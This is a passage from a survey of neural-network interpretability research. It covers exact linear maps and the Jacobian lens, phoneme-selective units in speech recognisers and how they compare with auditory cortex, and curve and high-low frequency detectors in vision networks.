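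The activation function Swish, for example, is x·σ(x), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 2, σ is 0.88, so the function acts like multiplication by 0.88 and gives 1.76. Golden treated attention and normalisation in the same way, extending the approach that Elhage and colleagues used for attention-only models in 2021. For models up to Qwen 3 14B, the maps reproduced the final activation with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, about the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

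In a ReLU network, the frozen map and the gradient are the same, but with Swish they differ. At x = 2, the true slope is 1.09, while the frozen map's slope is 0.88. If x rises to 3, the correct output is 2.86. The true slope predicts 2.85, and the frozen map predicts 2.64. The frozen map divides up the existing output exactly, but it predicts changes less accurately than the gradient does. Golden states that each map is accurate only at its own prompt.

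The tiny error is also weaker evidence about mechanism than it sounds, because infinitely many matrices map any given nonzero input to a given output. A better reason to take these maps seriously is that Golden derived them from the model's own operations and could interpret some of their contents. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest directions in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "only", the word the model predicted.

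In a small pilot, Golden took the map for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer and mixed its output into the model's activations on other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Gemma 3 12B, prompted about a trip to New York, described a nonexistent Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". The maps clearly encode the concept, but three examples are too few to show that they steer a model better than simpler methods do.

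Golden extended the exact case to a kind of network earlier researchers had not covered. The workshop version of the paper credits Mohan's work on images but cites neither Wang's study nor the speech study. Arcadia Science (2025) later traced the work from Wang, through image models, to Golden.

Another approach is to build a network whose map is easier to read. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that a ReLU network's map is exact, but its weights need not be meaningful. B-cos networks replace ordinary weighted sums with an operation that favors weights pointing in the same direction as the input, so large weights tend to resemble the parts of the input that matter. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts existing language models to this design. Each converted model has one exact linear map per input, and a token's score is its contribution to the predicted class. These explanations describe the converted model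 rather than the original.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers went in the opposite direction and averaged the maps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, in this case from the activations at one layer to those at the final layer. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts and over pairs of token positions, and used the result to turn an activation into a ranked list of words:

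lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h)).

J is the averaged Jacobian, h is the activation, norm rescales the result, W_U is the model's own matrix for converting final activations into word scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The Jacobian is averaged to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the way the model uses the concept in one particular prompt.

The average of several inputs' exact maps is usually not exact for any of those inputs. In the small network, the average of (3, 1) and (2, 2) is (2.5, 1.5), which gives 6.5 instead of 7 for the first input and 5.5 instead of 6 for the second. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found that the averages in four open language models did not resemble the Jacobians for individual prompts. They showed that averaging favours directions whose effects grow or persist through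 the layers, stay steady from token to token, and are similar across contexts. A direction that has a large effect in one prompt and the opposite effect in another can disappear from the lens, even though a map for either prompt alone would include it.

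## Case studies in speech and sound

The exact maps that Nagamine and Mesgarani built for a speech recogniser were the last step in a series of studies that began with single units. Speech suited this kind of research because phoneticians had already named much of what a unit might respond to. A phoneme is the smallest piece of sound that can change a word, like the first sounds of "bad" and "dad". Consonants differ in manner of articulation (how the speaker blocks the air) and place of articulation (where the blockage is). A phonetician would call a unit that responded to /p/, /b/, /m/, /f/ and /v/ a detector of sounds made with the lips, while someone who knew only the alphabet might call it polysemantic.

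### Sonar echoes and Japanese consonants

In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terry Sejnowski published an analysis of the hidden units in a network that distinguished a metal cylinder from rocks by their sonar echoes. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes that accompany their data, lists 208 echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from rocks. Each echo is represented by 60 numbers that measure the energy in different frequency bands. When the training and test sets covered the same range of angles, a network without hidden units classified 73.1% of new echoes correctly. Three hidden units raised this to 87.6%, and twelve to 90.4%. Three trained listeners scored between 88% and 97%, though they may have heard details that the 60 numbers leave out.

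Gorman and Sejnowski found that the hidden units in their network had learned features similar to those human listeners reported using. This similarity is encouraging, but people can't always say what they are listening for, so it is weak evidence of what a unit does.

A year later, researchers could point to particular weights. In *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1989) trained networks to distinguish the Japanese consonants "b", "d" and "g". They used recordings of 5,240 words by three professional announcers and trained a separate network for each speaker. The networks correctly identified 98.5% of new examples, compared with 93.7% for hidden Markov models, the leading method of the time.

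The first hidden layer had eight units. Each had 48 weights, one for each of 16 frequency bands at three moments ten milliseconds apart, and applied them at every position in the recording. Convolutional networks reuse weights in the same way across the width and height of an image. Printed as a grid, a unit's weights look like a small picture of the sound it detects.

Waibel and colleagues compared the syllables "da" and "do", which differ in their second formant, a band of strong frequencies that shifts as the speaker's mouth changes shape. In "do" this formant falls after the consonant, and the fourth unit fired strongly. That unit's weights matched a formant that starts near 1,600 Hz and then falls or rises. In "da" the formant hardly falls, and the third unit fired instead. Its weights matched a steady or slightly falling formant that starts near 1,800 Hz. Later layers connected both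 patterns to the answer "d".

Waibel and colleagues found that their speech network had formed "alternate internal representations" of one concept. They also found a unit that stayed on except at the start of the vowel, and later layers used that gap to locate the consonant. When they shifted a "do" 30 milliseconds earlier or later, the detectors' responses shifted with it and the network still identified the sound correctly.

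Their argument used both the weights and the units' behaviour, as the argument for curve detectors would 31 years later. But they illustrated it with only a few syllables, and they didn't test the effect of switching units off. The layer has only eight units, so a reader can at least inspect all of them.

### Testing a network like a patient

The next study in this line borrowed its measurements from neuroscience. Mesgarani's *Reverse-engineering the cortical processing of speech* describes recordings from people with epilepsy who had electrode grids on the surface of the brain, usually for seven to ten days, so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. The recordings covered 500 sentences from 400 speakers. Mesgarani and colleagues wanted to know which speech sounds each site in the auditory cortex responded to most strongly.

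Mesgarani and colleagues used a phoneme selectivity index. For each site and phoneme, the index counts how many other phonemes produce a reliably different response. A site that responds strongly to /s/ and /z/ and weakly to everything else scores high on both. A site's scores for all the phonemes form a profile, and clustering can group sites with similar profiles. Most of the preferences they showed were for groups of phonemes with a shared feature, such as nasals (/m/, /n/) or plosives (/p/, /t/, /k/ and others made by stopping the air and releasing it), rather than for single phonemes.

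Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015), in *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, applied the same index to a network with five hidden layers of 256 units. Each unit used a sigmoid activation function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The input was 11 successive slices of sound, about a tenth of a second in all, each described by the energy in each frequency band and how fast that energy was changing. The output layer had 41 units, one for each label. The network was trained on clean recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*.

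The units had response profiles like those of the brain sites. One responded to sounds that begin with a complete closure of the mouth, such as /b/, /d/, /k/ and "ch". Another responded only to the voiceless sounds in that group, and a third responded to sounds made with the lips. Preferences for manner and place of articulation appeared in the first hidden layer and became clearer in deeper ones.

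To measure this for a whole layer, Nagamine and colleagues used an F-ratio, which in outline is

F = variance between phonemes / variance within a phoneme.

Suppose a unit's average activation is 2 for one phoneme and 6 for another, so the variance between them is 4. If examples of the same phoneme have a variance of 1, the ratio of between-phoneme to within-phoneme variance is 4. If they have a variance of 16, the ratio is 0.25, and the unit's activation distinguishes the two phonemes poorly. The same calculation works for other groupings, such as the speaker's gender.

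They then examined how the network handles the many ways people pronounce a phoneme. For each phoneme, they took the units with an index of at least 25 and grouped the recorded examples by those units' responses. In the first hidden layer, the groups for /t/ included one where it mostly followed a hissing sound like /s/, as in "stop", and one where it didn't. Unit 83 responded to both the hiss and the /t/. Units 135 and 65 responded to the /t/ but not the hiss. Unit 135 also responded to other high-pitched plosives, and unit 65 to sounds like "sh" and "ch".

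Nagamine and colleagues concluded that each unit becomes tuned to a particular acoustic version of a feature, and that together the units let the network assign very different sounds to one phoneme. This reproduces Waibel's finding about "d" in a much larger network, using all the phonemes of English and a score instead of a few worked examples. The /t/ example is less clear than Waibel's, though, because the network's input included about 50 milliseconds before the moment in question, which often contained the preceding /s/. Unit 83 may be detecting a neighbouring sound rather than a kind of /t/. Testing this would take recordings with the same /t/ spliced after different sounds.

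### From units to the function they compute

The selectivity index describes what units respond to, but not what each layer does to the sound. Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2016), in *On the Role of Nonlinear Transformations in Deep Neural Network Acoustic Models*, approached that by measuring how far each layer departs from a linear function. They fitted the best linear prediction of the activations,

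y ≈ Ax + b,

and treated the remaining error as the nonlinear part.

The two-pixel network illustrates this measure. Suppose each pixel's brightness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best linear prediction of the hidden unit max(0, x₁ − x₂) is half the signed difference plus a constant. It accounts for 75% of the variation in the unit's activation, so the hidden layer's nonlinear share is 25%. The output is the absolute difference, which is as likely to be large when the left pixel is bright as when it is dark. No linear prediction of the output does better than guessing the average, so its nonlinear share is 100%.

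In the speech network, too, the error grew from each hidden layer to the next, as expected, since every layer adds another nonlinear function. More usefully, Nagamine and colleagues showed which sounds the nonlinearity affected by comparing examples of /p/, /t/ and /k/ that a classifier could already separate with examples that it could not. These phonemes are easy to confuse because they are all voiceless plosives and differ only in place of articulation. The early layers acted on the easy examples, while the deeper layers acted mostly on the hard ones and moved them further apart at each step.

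This suggests that one reason depth helps is that extra layers can focus on the minority of sounds that the first layers leave mixed up. Nagamine and colleagues more cautiously offered this as a partial explanation of why deep networks perform well.

The 2017 paper connected the units' preferences with the function the network applies. In the exact linear map for one input, each output has one weight for each number in the input. For a speech network, those numbers represent frequency bands at successive moments, so the weights form a small picture of a sound, like the ones Waibel printed. These pictures cover the whole network, while Waibel's covered only the first layer.

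*Feature Representation and Transformation in Multilayer Perceptron Acoustic Models* (Nagamine, 2017) reports that the network formed "prototypical templates" for the variations within each class. If it had recognised every /t/ by one shared property, the maps for different examples of /t/ should have looked much alike. The maps also emphasised the dimensions of the input that best separated the phonemes. This agrees with the earlier result about units and is stronger evidence, because the map gives the calculation that produced the answer, while an activation only accompanies the answer.

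Templates can also summarise exact maps without averaging them all together. One could group similar maps first, but would have to decide how many groups to use.

### A French network, and networks without labels

The 2015 study examined one network trained on English, so its findings might not have applied to others. In 2016, *Inferring phonemic classes from CNN activation maps using clustering techniques*, by Pellegrini and Mouysset, credited that study and applied the same kind of analysis to a convolutional network for French. The network had two convolutional layers followed by three layers of 1,024 ReLU units, and was trained on 100 hours of speech by 120 people reading from *Le Monde*.

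They took the network's activations for 100 examples of each of 33 phones (the labelled sounds) and used a clustering program to sort them into 33 groups without the labels. They scored the groups with an F-measure, which is high only if each group contains mostly one phone and most of that phone's examples. The raw input scored between 30% and 40%. The first convolutional layer scored 34%, so it added little or nothing by this measure, but the last hidden layer reached 74%. The network had classified all the examples correctly, so the scores don't show what happens inside it when it makes a mistake.

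When the program selected the number of groups automatically, it produced seven, which roughly matched recognisable phonetic classes. One contained 92% of the nasal consonants, another 93% of the medium and open vowels, and another 68% of the plosives. The French "r" and "l" were spread over several groups. A different clustering method produced 17 groups and split the plosives into voiced plosives, /t/, and /p/ together with /k/. The broad classes hold up under both methods, but the number of groups depends on the method.

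Pellegrini and Mouysset also found a first-layer map that changed with how open the mouth is for a vowel but was largely insensitive to whether the vowel is made at the front or the back. Manner and place therefore appear in a second language and a second type of network, which is good evidence for universality at the level of broad classes. Nobody compared the two networks unit by unit, so we don't know whether they have matching units.

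Both networks learned from phone labels, which infants don't have. Räsänen, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2016), in *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether a network could learn phoneme categories from sound alone. They trained one network with labels, using the same layout as in 2015, and two kinds without. The unlabelled networks were trained to model or reconstruct their input, usually after passing it through a narrow middle layer. They hoped that phonemes would take fewer numbers to describe than the sound itself, so that a narrow layer would preserve them.

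The main data were 4,620 training sentences and 1,620 test sentences from TIMIT, a collection of American English with hand-labelled phones. How well a layer separated the phones was measured by labelling each activation according to its nearest neighbours. Training with labels improved this accuracy by up to 11% over the raw input, and the layers lost some of their information about the speaker's gender. Training without labels improved accuracy by at most 2.7%, and the layers lost no information about gender. In one network trained without labels, which had only eight units in its middle layer, accuracy fell from 59.4% in the first layer to 38.2% in the last.

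Räsänen and colleagues tried wider and narrower networks, shorter stretches of sound, and a single speaker with a vocabulary of about 80 words, and got the same result. Phoneme structure in the earlier networks therefore came from the labels as well as the sound. The researchers left open the possibility of learning without labels, and suggested that networks with a longer memory, or with words or situations to learn from, might do better.

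In the study's unlabelled networks with a narrow middle, the F-ratio rose in the later layers while nearest-neighbour accuracy fell. Someone who calculated only the F-ratio would have reported growing selectivity for phonemes.

Its result on single units seems to contradict the 2015 paper, which shares two of its authors. In the network trained with labels, deeper layers as a whole separated the phones better, but their average unit carried no more information about the phone, and fewer units were highly informative. Räsänen and colleagues took this to mean that the deeper representation is distributed.

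The average unit could become less informative either because it takes part in more patterns or because it becomes more specialised. If there are 39 equally common phones, identifying one takes about 5.3 bits of information. A perfect detector of lip sounds, which switches on for exactly five phones, supplies about 0.55 bits. A perfect detector of /t/ alone supplies only 0.17 bits, because it stays off for the other 38. The profiles from 2015 could help decide between these explanations.

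### Recognisers that learn from text and pictures

Older recognisers used a network only to label short stretches of sound, and separate components assembled the labels into words. An end-to-end recogniser learns to turn sound directly into letters or words without phoneme labels, but it might still need something like phonemes as an intermediate step. Belinkov and Glass tested this by training probes on each layer of such a recogniser the year before their survey. Phones became easier to decode through most of the recurrent layers, then harder near the top.

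Also in 2017, Alishahi and two colleagues studied a network that learned to match spoken captions with pictures. Information about phonemes was clearest in the network's lower layers, though much of it remained in the top recurrent layer. Clustering the phonemes by the network's activations produced a hierarchy similar to the ones linguists use.

These results fit with the earlier ones if a layer's content depends on what the network outputs and how close the layer is to that output. In the English and French phoneme recognisers, the phones kept getting clearer up to the last hidden layer because the next step was to name them. When a network has to produce text or find a picture instead, phonemes are an intermediate stage. The results are also evidence that a network can learn phonemes without exact phoneme labels, as long as training gives it some other reason to tell words apart. Even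 a coarse task can be enough. A network trained only to distinguish vowels from consonants also seemed to group sounds by manner and place of articulation.

In 2019 Stephenson and colleagues described the same process geometrically. The activations that one word produces across speakers and sentences form a cloud, which they call a manifold. Two clouds are tangled if no flat boundary separates them. They become easier to separate if each one shrinks or occupies fewer dimensions. A layer can therefore make two words easier to separate without moving the centres of their clouds, an improvement that comparing average positions would miss.

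According to Intel's summary of the work, words and phonemes became untangled in later layers, as did some higher-level categories such as parts of speech. In recurrent layers, the clouds also became smaller and lower-dimensional from one time step to the next. Differences between speakers faded, and clouds for individual speakers became untangled only in a network trained to recognise speakers.

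Pellegrini and Mouysset cite a 2012 study by Mohamed, Hinton and Penn that had already found speaker differences fading. In the study's two-dimensional plots, the same speech by different people lined up better in deeper layers. Stephenson and colleagues extended that observation by measuring the clouds in the full space rather than in plots, which can mislead. By comparing training tasks, they also showed that a network discards whatever its task doesn't require.

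Recognisers have improved since these studies. Pellegrini and Mouysset mention an error rate of 20.1% on TIMIT phones for a convolutional network. By 2023, a version of Wav2vec2, a model that first learns from unlabelled speech, reached 8.3%. Its output is less informative than its accuracy suggests, because it usually gives one phone nearly all the probability and its ranking of the others can look random. Researchers who wanted to know which Dutch phones were confusable for the model therefore probed its hidden layers.

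Abdullah (2024) studied variation in speech in a doctoral thesis at Saarland University. The thesis begins with networks that identify the language someone is speaking. Abdullah writes that machine learning researchers had mostly tried to make networks perform well despite such variation, and asks instead how networks represent it. Nagamine and colleagues had studied the same question in a phoneme recogniser in 2015, and Waibel's comparison of "da" and "do" was an early answer to it.

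### Speech networks as models of the brain

Mesgarani's group used deep networks to study the brain and ideas from the brain to improve speech recognisers. They had used a linear model to reconstruct the sound a patient heard from activity in the cortex, and then found that a deep network was more accurate. Activity recorded in the auditory cortex had also stayed fairly stable in noise. A fixed model of the cells couldn't explain why, but a model with synaptic depression, in which a connection weakens with repeated use, did better. When the group added a similar mechanism to a phoneme recogniser, the average activation of its units changed less in noise.

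The shared profiles show that networks and cortex sort speech sounds in similar ways, but not that they learned to do so by similar means or that they use the same steps. Phonemes that share a manner or place of articulation also tend to sound alike, so any system that separates speech sounds may group them by these features. The 2015 network learned from 41 labels, which no listener's brain has, and Räsänen's unlabelled networks did not develop the increasing selectivity.

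In a 2012 experiment by Mesgarani and Edward Chang, patients heard two people speaking at once and had to follow one of them. The sound reconstructed from the patients' cortical activity resembled the speaker they were attending to. When they answered wrongly, the reconstruction no longer favoured that speaker. A feed-forward network with fixed weights gives the same activations for the same mixture regardless of which speaker the listener is trying to follow, so it can describe at most part of this process.

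Later comparisons used whole networks instead of single units. In 2023 neuroscientists reported that the layers of modern speech networks correlated well with activity throughout the pathway from the auditory nerve to the speech cortex, and that deeper layers corresponded better to higher areas. Models trained without labels did at least as well as models trained with them. This study measured something different from Räsänen's, so both results can hold even though they seem opposed. A layer can predict brain activity well without separating phonemes any better than the layer below it.

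The training differed too. Räsänen's networks had to reproduce their whole input, about a tenth of a second of sound. Models like Wav2vec2 learn to infer hidden stretches of a longer recording from the surrounding sound, which encourages them to represent units of speech that recur in different voices. Training the 2015 architecture on that task and calculating the same selectivity index would show how much of the change comes from the task and how much from the size of the newer models.

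Correlation is also a weak test of whether a network resembles the brain in a way that matters. Other researchers came closer to an intervention. They compared the hidden layers of a speech recogniser with magnetic recordings of brain activity in people listening to the same words, then reorganised a hidden layer to follow the brain's patterns. Word recognition improved substantially. This improvement is harder to explain by a shared sensitivity to similar sounds, but a fair test would need a control in which the layer follows an equally structured pattern that doesn't come from a brain.

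## Case studies in vision

Speech researchers took their categories from phoneticians. Vision researchers could take whole experiments from neuroscientists.

### Edge filters

In V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, Hubel and Wiesel found two kinds of cell that respond most to edges or stripes at one orientation. A simple cell also needs the light and dark parts to fall in particular places, while a complex cell responds much the same wherever they fall.

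AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of weights for an 11-by-11-pixel patch in three colours. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, print all 96. Many are Gabor filters, which show a few parallel stripes at one orientation and spacing, much like the patterns that excite V1 cells. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, report that Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors make up most of the first layer in every vision network they had examined. InceptionV1's filters were messier than most, probably because error signals hardly reached the early layers during training.

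Gabor filters usually come in pairs whose weights are the negatives of each other. In the second layer of InceptionV1, some units add both members of a pair, along with other filters of similar orientation, and so respond to an edge whichever side is darker. The two-pixel network does the same. Its hidden units, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, are opposite edge detectors, and its output is a very small complex cell.

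Hardly anyone disputes that first-layer filters detect edges, because their weights apply directly to pixels and can be viewed as images. The weights of later layers apply to the outputs of other units, so viewing them as images shows much less.

### Projecting activations back to the pixels

In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to show what units in later layers respond to. They took the photographs that most strongly activated a unit and projected its activation back through the network to the pixels, producing an image of the parts of each photograph that had contributed. In their version of AlexNet, second-layer units responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, third-layer units to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer units to features such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer units to whole objects in varied poses. The top photographs for one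 fifth-layer unit seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed that it responded to the grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus's method discards negative signals on the way back to the image, as Guided Backprop does, so its pictures may also trace outlines that had little to do with the unit. They also slid a grey square over photographs and recorded how the activation of the strongest fifth-layer feature map changed, much as Zhou and colleagues later did with patches. This showed which part of a photograph mattered, but not which property of that part, such as its shape or texture.

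### Tests from area V4

V4 is a stage of the visual cortex between V1 and the areas that respond to whole objects. In 2001 Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor showed monkeys 362 pictures of 51 simple shapes, each at up to eight rotations, and found that many V4 cells respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on a shape's boundary. For example, a cell might respond to any shape with a sharp point at its upper left.

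They described each cell with a model that scores a point on the boundary by its curvature c and its angle a around the shape's centre:

score = exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) × exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²).

The cell responds best to curvature μ_c at angle μ_a, and the two σ values set how quickly the response falls off. If μ_a is 135° (upper left) and σ_a is 23°, a point with curvature μ_c scores 0.61 at 158° and 0.14 at 181°.

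Pospisil and colleagues showed the same 362 shapes to AlexNet and fitted the same model. AlexNet has over 1.5 million units, but most are copies of each other at different positions, so they had 22,096 to test. They excluded units that responded to too few shapes to compare with V4 cells. For unit 113, in the second layer, the fitted values correlated at 0.78 with the real activations, and the eight shapes that activated it most all had a sharp point at the upper left. The best-fitted V4 cell they illustrate had a correlation of 0.76 and responded to a sharp point on the left.

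From the second layer on, the typical unit fitted the model slightly better than the typical V4 cell in a sample of 109. But a cell's response to the same shape varies a little from one presentation to the next, which lowers its correlation with the model. With a correction for this variation, the typical V4 cell fitted better than the typical unit in any layer.

A flexible model might fit almost any set of responses, so they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes and fitted the model again. After shuffling, 99% of the correlations were below 0.07, whereas 99% of the original correlations were above it. They also tested an untrained AlexNet with random weights. About 14% of its units had correlations above 0.5, but none matched the highest correlations in the trained network. So the network's design accounts for some of the apparent curvature tuning, but not for the units with the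 highest correlations.

V4 cells also keep their preferences when a shape moves, but unit 113 did not. When the shapes moved 13 pixels left, it still responded at 87% of its maximum strength, though to an almost unrelated set of shapes. Photographs showed that the unit responded to lines at one orientation. The pointed shapes had excited it because they contained long edges at that orientation. A good fit to the curvature model was therefore poor evidence on its own that a unit detects curvature.

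Only the last four of the network's eight layers typically matched V4 cells in tolerating shifts in position. Units in the untrained network had far less of this tolerance, although people often say that convolutional networks have it by design because each filter repeats across the picture.

In the middle layers, the units that did best on both tests often responded to the edges of objects in photographs. One responded to the rounded lower borders of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the two layers before the output, the most effective photograph activated such units four to five times as strongly as the most effective simple shape, so curvature was probably only part of what they detected.

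The study ended by comparing units directly with cells. For 56 of the 109 V4 cells, the curvature model predicted responses better than any unit in AlexNet, and for the other 53 a unit did better. Most of these differences were too small to be reliable. Pospisil and colleagues concluded that the middle-layer units were the best available models of V4 that take an actual image as input. They published the units' numbers so that others could find out how the network computes them.

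### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues wanted to persuade sceptics that at least one family of units in a network detects something people can name. They chose curves because they are one step beyond edges, easy to draw, and close enough to the input to trace back to it. Most of the article is about ten units in one layer of InceptionV1, and the most detailed tests are of one of them, unit 379.

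That unit was active in 11% of cases. To find out what activated it, Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing the activations, into four groups: curves at the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation, and pictures without a curve. The groups separated well at high activations, but the unit was off or barely on most of the time. Weighted by how often each activation level occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output.

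Cammarata and colleagues think the true share is higher, because many pictures labelled "unrelated" turned out to contain faint curves. They found these by visualising which earlier units had excited unit 379 in each picture. This method is partly circular, since the unit's strongest inputs are arranged along a curve and the visualisation would therefore tend to show one.

The drawn stimuli are better evidence. The team varied the orientation and radius of artificial curves, and some raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Filling in the shape or changing its colours made little difference. They also drew angles to check whether the unit responded to any edges at roughly the right orientation. It responded somewhat when either side of an angle lined up with its preferred curve, and more strongly as they rounded the angle off. A test like this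 would have revealed the problem with AlexNet's unit 113.

The same drawings showed a weakness in the units, whose activation could change by several standard deviations after barely visible changes in orientation or radius. The units also responded to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the marks on a clock face. The team had several explanations for this but did not favour any of them.

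All this describes behaviour, as the V4 study did. The later work mainly added an explanation from the weights. "Zoom In" had already described the pattern of excitation along the curve. The weights of detectors for different orientations are also rotated versions of one another, so one description covers the family. The pictures of these weights simplify the network slightly, because they multiply two sets of weights together and ignore a ReLU between them.

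In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their account by building the detectors by hand. They wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, without training, and compared the result with InceptionV1 on drawn curves. The artificial units approximately matched the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the algorithm they described is enough to detect curves in about the way the network does. The test is weaker evidence about the many small weights they left out, which might matter more in photographs than in drawings.

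| | Pospisil and colleagues | *Curve Detectors* and *Curve Circuits* |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AlexNet | InceptionV1 |
| Units | 22,096 screened | Ten in one layer, one in most detail |
| Stimuli | 362 shapes from V4 experiments, photographs | Drawn curves and angles, photographs |
| Tuning | Curvature and its place on a shape's boundary | Orientation and radius of a curve |
| Controls | Shuffled responses, untrained network, shifted shapes | Angles, changes of colour and fill, blind labels |
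| Recordings from animals | 109 V4 cells for curvature, 39 for shifts | None |
| Mechanism | Left to later research | Weights read, then rebuilt by hand |

The two projects' findings differed slightly. The V4 tests measure whether a unit is tuned to a curve's position on an object, and whether that tuning holds when the object moves. A curve detector in InceptionV1 responds to a curve at one place in the picture, whether or not the curve belongs to an object. But both projects showed that training a network to classify photographs produces units tuned to curvature, and the earlier study did so with stronger statistical controls and on far more units.

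Both also drew on Pasupathy and Connor. "Zoom In" cites their 2001 paper, and "Curve Detectors" credits experiments on biological neurons as the inspiration for its drawn stimuli. "Zoom In" cites other comparisons between networks and the brain, but not the 2018 study that compared V4 cells with single units in AlexNet. The omission doesn't show whether the group knew of the study. Readers who came to the subject through "Zoom In" would have learned that curve detectors probably exist in animals, but not about the AlexNet comparison.

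### High-low frequency detectors

One would expect a vision system to detect curves, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) described a family of units that nobody on the team had expected. These fifteen units in InceptionV1 respond when one side of a region contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency). In photographs, this often happens where an object in focus meets a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head against foliage.

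To see how the network builds these units, they approximated the weights into each one as

W(p, i) ≈ a(p) hᵢ + b(p) lᵢ,

where p is a position in the region and i is a unit in an earlier layer. The numbers hᵢ and lᵢ can't be negative, and each list defines a weighted group of earlier units. One group turned out to respond to fine textures at almost any orientation and the other to coarse ones. The functions a(p) and b(p) say where each group excites or inhibits the detector.

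With just two positions, left and right, a detector might compute

max(0, H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left),

where H and L are the responses of the fine and coarse groups. If there are leaves on the left and blurred sky on the right, H_left and L_right are 1 and the others are 0, so the output is 2. If there are leaves on both sides, the output is 0. With the sides swapped, the total is −2 and the ReLU makes it 0.

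Units in the next layer combine detectors for opposite directions, so they respond to the change whichever side is blurred. Eight of the 20 units there with the strongest connections to the family help to detect boundaries, mostly between objects. The team found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet, 29% to 33% of the way through each network. In the three other networks whose weights they analysed, the detectors were also built from a fine and a coarse group. This is better evidence for the universality of circuits than "Zoom In" offered a year earlier, although the networks had similar designs and mostly similar training pictures.

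Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature first in a network and later in an animal would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (February 2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues reported cells in mice that closely fit the description. They recorded thousands of V1 cells while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a network to predict each cell's responses. For each cell, they then used the network to generate 20 pictures that differed as much as possible while each still produced at least 85% of the cell's highest predicted response. The features shared by all 20 pictures are the ones the cell needs, and it tolerates changes in the rest.

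For many cells, one part of the picture always contained the same pattern, while the other contained a texture that tended to have finer detail and could shift without much effect on the cell's response. Photographs that strongly excited these cells often had an object boundary between the two parts, so Ding and colleagues suggest that the cells help to separate objects from their backgrounds. The units in InceptionV1 seem to do the same.

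The network that generated the pictures might have introduced a pattern of its own, so Ding and colleagues showed the pictures to the same mice the next day. Across 500 cells in eight mice, the varied pictures produced on average 75% of the response to each cell's single best picture, fairly close to the 85% the network had predicted.

The match isn't exact, because the coarse half of a mouse cell's region needs a particular pattern, whereas the InceptionV1 units seem to accept coarse texture in general. The two groups also had some contact before "Zoom In" appeared, when Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the mouse study, discussed links to neuroscience with Olah's group. But the mouse study's search started from the cells' responses and could have produced any kind of picture, so its result is fairly strong confirmation of a feature first described in an artificial network.

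### Vision circuits after 2021

After the circuits programme moved to language models, the methods that researchers developed there came back to vision.

The ten curve detectors were together supposed to cover every orientation, but they left two large gaps near the top of the range. Units that respond to two different curves only partly filled these gaps. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors in the gaps. These detectors were directions spread over several units, some of which had been hard to interpret.

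*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found curve detectors in transformers that process a picture as a grid of patches. It tested them as the 2020 article had, with drawn curves at many angles. It also found features that track where a patch is in the picture, using

I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ],

where T is the number of patches, f_p is how often the feature is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. A feature that is equally active everywhere scores 0. One that is always on in the top half and always off in the bottom half scores log 2, or 0.69. The paper counted anything above 0.05 as a position detector, and reports that other reasonable cut-offs gave similar results.

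While retraining InceptionV1 to make its later units easier to read, Cammarata also worked with Fel, Jacobs and others on *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which questions whether curve detectors are separate features. The paper replaces the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions. Its method limits how many blocks can be active at once but lets the activation vary freely within each active block. On artificial data with known structure, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each underlying feature. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53% because it broke each feature into pieces.

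In InceptionV1, they found that the curve detectors all read from one continuous curve in activation space. In a simplified version, two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, could represent the orientation θ of a curve in the picture. A unit that responds best to orientation φ could then compute

cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ = cos(θ − φ).

If a unit's response is the cosine of the angle between a curve and the unit's preferred orientation, a curve at 30° gives 1 in a unit tuned to 30° and 0.5 in a unit tuned to 90°. Ten or a hundred such units could all be computed from the same two numbers, the cosine and sine of the curve's angle. Real curve detectors are more sharply tuned than this, which requires extra components that vary faster around the circle. Fel and colleagues report finding such components.

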